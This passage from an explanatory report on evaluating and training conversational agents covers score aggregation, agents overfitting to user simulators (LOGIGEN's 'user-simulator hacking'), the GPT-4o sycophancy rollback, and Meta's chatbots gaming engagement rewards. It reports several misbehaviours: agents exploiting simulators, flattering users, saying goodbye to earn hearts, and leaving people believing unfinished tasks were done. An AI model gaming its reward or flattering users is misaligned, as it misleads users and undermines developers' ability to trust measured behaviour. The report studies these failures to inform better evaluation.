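In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that explains why a cleverer way of combining rankings will not solve the problem. Arrow wrote about voters, but the theorem also applies to criteria. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of rankings of three or more agents into one consistent overall ranking. The rule should put A above B if every criterion does, and the order of A and B should depend only on how the criteria rank those two, not on any third agent. Arrow proved that a rule can meet these conditions only if a single criterion always determines the order, regardless of the others. Counting wins in pairs fails because it can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Awarding points for first, second and third place avoids such cycles, but adding a third agent can then reverse the order of the other two.

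Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which discard the size of the differences. In a ranking, C's four-point lead over A in efficiency counts no more than a one-point lead would. If the scores share a common scale, adding them up meets all of Arrow's conditions. The totals give a consistent order, A ranks above B whenever it scores higher on every criterion, the order of A and B depends only on their own scores, and no single criterion always decides the result. So the theorem does not show that weighted averages are incoherent or that an overall grade is meaningless.

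Adding scores for different criteria requires weights, such as how many points of empathy equal one point of clarity. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing ranks with scores does not escape Arrow's result if the scores have no common unit. Putting every score on a scale from 1 to 10, or expressing it as a percentage, does not supply that unit. ImpactBench's pass rates are all percentages, but avoiding pet names surely matters less than avoiding dangerous medical advice. PARADISE derived its weights from callers' satisfaction, but without such data, somebody has to choose them.

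A common shortcut is to rescale each criterion so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, A's total becomes 1.20 and C's 1.25. An agent D that scores 5 for clarity, 6 for empathy and 0 for efficiency would not be a serious candidate, but including it widens the range for efficiency, so A's total rises to 1.60 while C's stays at 1.25. Adding D therefore reverses the order of A and C, which Arrow's condition rules out.

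Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on a ranking. In ImpactBench, the best and worst models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harm but by only 15.9 in being helpful, so if the two are weighted equally, differences in avoiding harm will usually determine the ranking. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that rankings shifted with the weights, the benchmarks included and the age of the simulated users. Models stayed in the same broad groups, but some with adjacent ranks swapped places.

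PatientAgentBench's published scores are enough to calculate what weight on conversational quality would change the top-ranked model. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 4.25 to 4.22. The two would tie if the weight rose from 0.9 to about 2.0, which would make conversational quality as important as clinical safety, and GPT-5.5 would lead at any higher weight. Few clinicians would weight it that heavily, so Opus's lead is fairly robust for medical use, but a company that used the models mainly to explain bills might reasonably do so.

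### Should a scorecard have a headline grade?

The best argument for a headline grade is that people have to choose anyway. A parent comparing two labels with fourteen grades each will probably count the As or look at the first line, and both methods weight the grades in ways nobody has thought about. If experts choose the weights and publish them, others can at least object. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives the exact weights of the nine tests behind the well-known model ranking, with a quarter each for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, so readers who care only about coding can recalculate the scores.

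An average over dozens of metrics is also much less noisy than a single metric, provided the errors don't all run in the same direction. Each ImpactBench metric is based on six conversations per model, so changing one verdict moves the pass rate by 17 points. The broad groupings of models stayed the same when the weights changed, so a coarse grade can probably separate strong models from weak ones.

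The main argument against a headline grade is that a good average can hide a dangerous failure, which is also the reason for the thresholds in *EVA-Bench*. Under PatientAgentBench's rules, an agent that gives a suicidal patient no crisis line must receive 1 for clinical safety. If it scored 5 on everything else, that conversation would still average 4.04, higher than the overall average of six of the ten models. Vatanparvar and colleagues therefore say that their aggregate is not a safety gate and that users should inspect each dimension.

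A headline score also encourages developers to work on whatever raises it. The Intelligence Index gives 5% of its weight to avoiding false answers in a test of factual knowledge. If each component runs from 0 to 100, a 20-point improvement on that component adds one point to the index, which is the gap between the two leading models. The announcement lists no component for tone, clarity or empathy.

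An overall score can also change because the tests behind it change. The latest version of the index added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three others, and Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one had widened from 3 points to 12. The overall scores don't show how much of this comes from the models and how much from the change in tests. ImpactBench could have the same problem because anyone may propose metrics. If every metric counts equally, thirty new ones on emotional dependence will give that topic more weight. MIT Media Lab also notes that some measured behaviours are very similar, such as compliments and excessive praise, and an average may count these twice.

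A company that monitors its own agent often doesn't need a single overall score. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Lowe's that evaluates about 50,000 chatbot records a day, with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and tone. If clarity falls, the company can investigate the drop without deciding how to weigh clarity against helpfulness.

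MIT Media Lab says that ImpactBench imposes no single weighting and names no best model, because readers should concentrate on the areas that matter to them. However, the sample labels open with an overall grade, such as B+ for a score of 0.70, and calculating that score requires weights.

Setting minimum standards makes the choice of agent depend less on weights. Suppose a clinic requires an agent to pass on clinical safety in at least 95% of PatientAgentBench conversations and on triage in at least 80%. Only Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 qualify. GPT-5.5, second in the overall ranking, is excluded because it passes on triage in 76%. If the clinic then picks the remaining agent with the best conversational quality, it will choose GPT-5.4, which is fourth overall. The clinic still has to justify its thresholds, since it would have chosen GPT-5.5 if it had required 75% on triage.

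## Training an agent against a simulated customer: the LOGIGEN experiment

An agent in training needs far more conversations than people could supply, so a user simulator usually plays the customer. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent adapts too closely to one simulator. LOGIGEN is a collection of about 20,000 training tasks, developed at Baidu and Tsinghua University and set in more than 2,000 invented businesses, such as hotels, shops and insurers.

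### The training loop

Each business has a written policy and a database that rejects changes the policy forbids. The simulator receives a description of what the customer wants, and the agent receives the policy and tools for reading and changing records. The simulator writes a message, and the agent replies or uses a tool. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that the customer has what they wanted, when it has gone too far off course to recover, or when it reaches 50 turns. A program then compares the database with the correct end state. As in τ-bench, a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

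To adjust the agent, the training algorithm has it attempt the same task eight times and gives each attempt an advantage,

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all eight rewards. If two attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes what the agent wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the others less likely. Zeng and colleagues add a penalty for single steps that break the policy or undo progress, because a successful attempt can also contain mistakes. If all eight attempts succeed, there is little to choose between them, so a customer who makes every task easy teaches the agent very little.

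The simulator affects the reward here even though it never rates the agent, because the agent depends on it for information and for the signal to stop. Suppose a certain phrase reliably gets the simulator to reveal its whole brief. Attempts that contain the phrase will succeed more often, and training will make the phrase more common, even if real customers would not react to it.

### One simulator at two temperatures

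A simulator's predictability depends partly on its temperature. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature T changes the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged. At 0.1, if the only two possible words start at 60% and 40%, they end up at about 98% and 2%, so the simulator will give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same conversation.

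Zeng and colleagues trained two agents on a subset of their tasks, both starting from the language model Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer for both, at a temperature of 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The researchers tracked the agents' scores on τ²-bench, an extended version of τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and also with GPT-4.1, which they had not used in training.

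The low-temperature agent earned more reward in training, and earlier. Its test score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high, but its retail score with GPT-4.1 peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The high-temperature agent earned less reward in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent's. A developer who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong agent and trained it too long.

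The drop is evaluator overfitting. Only the customer changed between the two tests, which used the same benchmark and the same kind of database check, so the drop cannot come from a quality that one score counted and the other left out. The reward omits tone and clarity, but the check would not detect a decline in either.

Zeng and colleagues call the effect "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek. The curves fit a more ordinary explanation equally well, that the agent had little practice with customers who express themselves differently and got worse at dealing with them. The higher training reward at low temperature is weak evidence of hacking by itself, since an erratic customer also makes tasks harder.

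The experiment had no human users, so it cannot show how either agent would do with real customers. GPT-4.1 may also differ from real customers in some of the same ways as DeepSeek, such as by being too polite, which Zhou and colleagues found in simulated customers.

The finding also affects LOGIGEN's main result. The best agent, trained at a temperature of 1.0, solved 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in that test too, but many of the rival agents' scores come from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer. A test of the best agent with GPT-4.1 would have been more convincing.

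### Assistants tested with people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, did include people, although they studied open-ended chat, not customer service. They trained copies of one small assistant and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Two judges scored each whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. The judges were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to find out for itself.

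Afterwards, 283 people worked with two assistants side by side on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from there.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the role-playing simulator (0 to 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
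| With the fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| With a second fine-tuned simulator, new to all three | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant (the 95% confidence interval for how often they preferred it is 46.5% to 54.9%). People did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one, and they chose it over the role-play-trained one 57.3% of the time. Both leads are modest, since people still chose the other assistant about two times in five.

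The third row of the table shows that a gain in tests with a new simulator may not carry over to people. The role-play-trained assistant gained 12 points with a simulator it had not been trained with, but people noticed no difference. The simulated conversations covered many kinds of request while the human ones covered only writing, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the judges were the same as in training. If the assistant had learned to produce answers those judges score highly, testing it with a different simulated user would not reveal this.

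A further test used different judges and 1,024 real conversations from WildBench, a benchmark built from WildChat. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator improved most on neutrality, specific detail and clarity, but its numerical accuracy and code correctness did not change significantly. In the user study, participants often called the assistant personal and natural, though some found its answers too long when they wanted short ones.

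### Simulators for training and for evaluation

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that simulators for training and for evaluation have different aims. A training simulator should respond as real users would in each situation. An evaluation simulator should predict how well the agent will do with real users. Its error is the difference between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with real ones.

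The second aim requires more than ranking agents correctly. Suppose two agents succeed with 10% and 20% of real users. In tests with one simulator, their success rates are 5% and 80%, and with another they are 15% and 25%. Both simulators rank the agents correctly, but only the second gives a useful idea of how good they are.

Bernard and Balog compared simple simulators on five sets of conversations and found that the two aims often conflicted. On one set, a simulator closer to the reference users on both measures of behaviour was off by 80 percentage points on the success rate, while a less similar one was off by 20. Six of the ten comparisons of rankings had a negative correlation.

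The evidence is thin. The simulators chose among very few types of action, and Bernard and Balog used a formula with hand-picked weights to decide which conversations had succeeded. They also trained no agents, so they only assume that a simulator that resembles users is good for training, and they leave open whether improving a simulator for training also improves it for evaluation, or the reverse. Still, the argument is sound in principle. A simulator that is too helpful but often forgets its instructions may produce the right success rate because the two faults cancel out, but an agent trained with it would learn to deal with customers unlike the real ones. A deliberately difficult simulated customer may also be good practice for an agent even though it makes the agent look worse than it is.

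There is also a practical reason to keep the two apart. An agent trained against a simulator may learn the simulator's quirks, which would make the simulator less reliable for evaluating that agent, however accurate it was at first.

### Varied simulators

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to vary a simulator, but it mostly changes the wording. A polite and forthcoming customer will usually remain so at a temperature of 1.0. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest mixing several language models, adding personas and having customers interrupt. Suh and colleagues tried random personas, such as an impatient user. On WildBench, the assistant trained with these personas beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for one trained with plain role-play and 68.4% for one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages.

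Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, used real conversations to decide which kinds of variety to add. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates ten personas for each task. The search favours versions whose simulated customers look human and cover the range of real ones, judged by 19 features such as message length and pushback. For customer service, the real customers came from the 495 τ-bench conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, real retail customers scored 0.78, the evolved personas 0.69, personas from a single prompt 0.20 and the standard simulator 0.08.

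The researchers then trained two agents to imitate successful conversations, one using only the standard simulator and the other also using the evolved personas. Because the agents learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, they had less opportunity to exploit a simulator. Thirty-six people held 239 chats with the two agents.

| | Standard simulator only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
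| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The second agent did better on everything except speed. If each agent handled about half of the chats, and the chats were independent, a difference in task success this large would occur by chance about one time in four. The drop in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference. Both agents left many people believing that an unfinished task was done, and training against more varied simulated customers did little to reduce this.

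### Held-out simulators

A held-out simulator is one that is not used to train the agent. The idea predates language-model simulators. In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) trained restaurant-booking systems with six simulators, then tested the systems with simulators they had not been trained with and with people. They credit Jost Schatzmann and colleagues with proposing such cross-tests in 2005. They also warned that a system trained with a simple simulator may score higher than one trained with a complex simulator and still do worse with real users.

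In the LOGIGEN experiment, a developer who tested the low-temperature agent with the held-out simulator, GPT-4.1, would have stopped training after about 650 steps. But GPT-4.1 would then have helped to select the agent, so the final test would need another simulator. Using several simulators is safer, provided that they actually behave differently. The 12-point gain that people did not notice suggests that a judge used to supply the reward also needs a held-out replacement for testing.

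Held-out simulators can expose overfitting but do not prevent it. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, they at least ranked the assistants correctly.

### Simulators fitted to real users

The remaining remedy is to calibrate the simulator on real conversations before training starts. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to do so. For a conversation of H turns, the difference between an agent's expected total reward with real users and with the simulator is at most

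R_max · Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over turns i = 0 to H − 1.

Here δᵢ measures how far the simulator's behaviour at turn i departs from a real user's, and R_max is the largest possible reward per turn. An early error counts for more because it affects every later turn. If the simulator is equally wrong at each turn, doubling a conversation from 7 turns to 14 raises the limit from 28 units to 105. The limit is a worst case, and errors may partly cancel out in practice.

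Wang and colleagues then trained a small agent with a plain simulator and with a calibrated one. They scored document editing by BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference text.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| With the plain simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In editing, training with the plain simulator made the agent worse than it was before training. The researchers attribute this to simulated users who accept bad edits or reveal the answer. In mathematics, the advantage of calibration was no larger than the variation between runs.

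The paper describes the calibration data as real human conversations, but according to its account of the experiments, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user both in those conversations and in the final tests. The experiment therefore shows that an agent does better when its training simulator imitates the simulator used to test it. This supports the mathematical argument, but it is not direct evidence of how the agent would perform with people.

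Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, did train their simulator on human data, using real conversations and users' own notes on why they had sent each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing the requirements midway or not answering a clarifying question. They report a τ-bench pass rate of 63.6% with real users. An agent running on GPT-5.5 came within 10.3 points of that with simulators built for the purpose, but scored between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading language models played the customer. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with the older GPT-5.2, and if Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap between real and simulated users reflects a better agent.

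They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine other simulators. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. This is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond one simulator, but no people took part in these tests.

The best evidence for calibration therefore remains the study with 283 people, which was limited to writing tasks and a small assistant. Calibration also needs real conversations from the relevant field, which a company launching a new service may not have, and it can go out of date during training. The WildChat users whose messages Suh and colleagues used were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may respond differently to an agent that asks more questions or makes different mistakes. Suh and colleagues propose retraining the simulator as the agent changes,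 or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short, so the simulator has less time to drift from what a person would do.

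## Two chatbots trained on user approval: GPT-4o and Meta's AI characters

A company with millions of users can train its agent on their reactions instead of using a simulator to predict what they would like. OpenAI used such reactions in an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days. Meta used them while developing its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities that people talk to for entertainment or company. Training on real users' approval avoids errors in a simulator's predictions, but approval can still leave out things that matter to users, such as whether the agent told them the truth.

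### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April. After the update, ChatGPT became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the plan "has potential".

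OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o's reward combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and neither statement gives the weights of the signals or a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

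When a reward has several parts, changing their weights alone can reverse an agent's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 2 points above flattery, and user feedback scores flattery 3 points above the correction. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the correction wins by 1 point, but with equal weights flattery wins by half a point.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, ran safety checks and asked experts to chat with the model. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one. None of these tests measured sycophancy. The results on fixed prompts generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

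Some of the expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Three employees told The New York Times, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, the company had the warning it needed but no measure of sycophancy to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

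By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

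OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release checks. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Other changes included giving hands-on testing more influence, trying some updates on volunteers first, and putting more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

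This failure is better described as an omitted or underweighted quality than as evaluator overfitting, because the improvement carried over to real people in the A/B test. Users' votes recorded whether they enjoyed a reply, and honesty affected the score only as far as they noticed and valued it. Many people complained once everyone had the update, but the most vocal users may differ from the average A/B test participant, and flattery may become more irritating over several days.

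### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They analyse an ideal form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a given prompt,

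change in rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

A is 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's responses. The covariance is taken over the same responses and is positive if those that agree with the false belief tend to have a higher e^(βr).

Suppose a model originally agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time, and the rewards for agreeing with it and correcting it differ by one point.

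| Strength of optimisation (β) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, if agreeing earns the extra point | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| Agreement, if correcting earns the extra point | 20% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

Best-of-n sampling has the same effect. If agreeing responses always score higher, the selected response will agree whenever at least one of the n candidates does, which happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. Optimisation raises agreement less when the model already gives the correct answer with high probability, so agreement that starts at 1% would reach only 7% at β = 2.

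Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on how far training goes. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer nine of them to a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so outrageous that they prefer it only 1% of the time. In the standard kind of reward model, the average reward for agreeing is slightly lower than for correcting, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement a little. Stronger optimisation mostly eliminates the outrageous reply and makes the other nine more common, and at β = 1 agreement has risen from 20% to 25%. A check early in training could miss the problem.

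To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of optimisation therefore depends on the questions people ask.

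Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing the idea, that raters may favour agreement partly because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. This should happen most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because an independent rater may not share the user's mistake.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example with a one-point advantage, a one-point penalty keeps agreement at exactly 20%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, however, because a response can endorse a claim through what it emphasizes. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training may exploit them, bringing back evaluator overfitting.

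### How much people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker preference for agreement than this explanation might suggest. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a language model to grade how much the responses in three sets of human comparisons validated the user. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers played the user, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less validating one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users voted, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values.

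Some of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right. In Chatbot Arena, the difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morals or relationships. For the same kind of mistaken claims in Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points. Whether human feedback rewards sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on who gives the feedback and what the researchers ask them to judge.

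Scoring social qualities separately can create a similar pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, chosen because judges were likely to confuse them with agreement. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They trained copies of a small model, some with these rubrics and others with rubrics for the opposite values. After 10 training steps, the models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points (39.9% compared with 36.9%). The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. But a developer who adds an empathy score to the reward should check whether the rubric defines empathy as agreeing.

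The study also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models when a short profile of the user came before the question.

### Training on hearts

Meta AI, the company's general assistant, lets users react to a message with a heart, and about one message in a thousand receives one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Across ten versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

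The researchers then trained three models with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. Each model answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

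The 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Helpfulness fell even though it was part of the reward throughout, and safety fell too. Rewarding a quality therefore doesn't guarantee that it will hold steady when another is added to the reward. The size of the decline in helpfulness is hard to judge, because the score comes from a reward model and has no natural zero, but the direction is clear. Han and colleagues chose the weight of 0.1 as the better balance. They also suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, so that a cheerful farewell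 couldn't make up for a useless answer.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a longer effort, covering 15 versions of the model behind the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring. Its stated goal was engagement, which it measured in two ways:

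breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged, over all users

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Engagement in the second formula could be the number of messages a user sent. A typical test lasted seven days. A tenth of users got the new version and another tenth kept the current one, and the team reported the percentage difference between the two groups on each measure.

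Depth can fall even if nobody sends fewer messages. If 50 people send 20 messages each, depth is 20 messages per person. If a better model attracts ten newcomers who send five messages each, and the original 50 still send 20 each, depth drops to 17.5. The team therefore needed both measures.

A live test takes a week and doesn't show which replies kept people talking, so it cannot supply the reward directly. Instead, the team trained a reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies, by minimising

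loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Smaller models predicted what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart or press thumbs up. For each new version, the team generated several replies to recent messages and kept the highest-scoring ones as examples to imitate. It then trained the model further by reinforcement learning on the annotator-based score.

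Before release, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's. It calculated this for conversations with ordinary users and for internal ones with staff and contractors. These are the results since the launch.

| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
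| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, and version 10 began sending them unprompted. The team credits pictures with most of the increase in breadth for those two versions.

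### Version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user conversations, but breadth did not improve and depth fell. Nie and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the reward model, much as in the 2022 over-optimisation experiments. The fall in depth is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. The stronger evidence of overfitting is that the version with the best predicted result produced almost no improvement with real users.

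The reward models may have gone out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to mid-October 2024 agreed with annotators on only 51% of the live-chat comparisons in the next batch, hardly better than chance. A 20-point gain in win rate, as judged by such a reward model, may reflect very little improvement that people would notice.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and to treat a large difference between the internal and user win rates as a warning. The table supports the warning better than the limit. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user conversations and had the two largest gains in breadth, so a strict limit would have blocked them. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but their appendix lists 68.1% for version 14. The difference between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much more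 clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 7 for the rest.

Eight releases with one failure are a weak test of either rule. The paper is also inconsistent about what distinguishes the two win rates. The main text refers to two sets of conversations, but a caption refers to reward models trained on different data. If one reward model scored both sets, the divergence means that version 12 had improved only on certain kinds of conversation. If there were two reward models, version 12 had learned to produce responses that scored well on only one of them.

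### Twelve measures beside the reward

The team also followed twelve measures of the replies themselves:

- unnecessary refusals, counted separately for internal and user conversations
- average length, and the shares of replies with lists or emojis
- positive sentiment and willingness to cooperate
- preachy tone and its absence, as two separate measures
- violations of the character's instructions
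- stock phrases and unbroken walls of text.

Several of these measures improved. Violations of the character's instructions, for example, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Nie and colleagues report that emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and that they corrected it by changing the annotators' instructions and the training data mix. But in their appendix, only 16.7% of version 12's replies contain an emoji, compared with 27.8% for version 1 and 20.2% for version 10. The other appendix figures for version 12 are mostly close to those for version 11. It is therefore unclear how much these measures helped identify the failure. The clearest evidence was the divergence in win rates and the live test.

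An experiment on emojis shows why it's useful to monitor replies as well as the reward. The team removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could no longer directly raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute the rise to the model copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They now clean those messages as well.

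None of the twelve measures covers flattery or factual accuracy, although accuracy fell when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which the team counts as an improvement. Some of these replies could contain unearned praise, which the measure does not separate from other positive sentiment.

Standard benchmarks cover some of what the twelve measures leave out. Version 7 scored 50.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0 for the Llama model it was based on. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6, compared with 86.0 for the Llama model. The loss on general knowledge was smaller (79.5 compared with 83.6). The pursuit of engagement does not clearly explain the loss in mathematics, because the MATH score was lowest in version 2, at 35.4, and rose to 58.7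 by version 14. MBPP rose to 70.0 in version 8 and then fell to 55.8 in version 14, the version with the largest gain in breadth. Users of an entertainment chatbot may not care about a loss in programming ability, but it would matter a great deal in a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-ups

In a small study, predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation closely matched the annotator-based reward model on which versions were better. Nie and colleagues still judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons.

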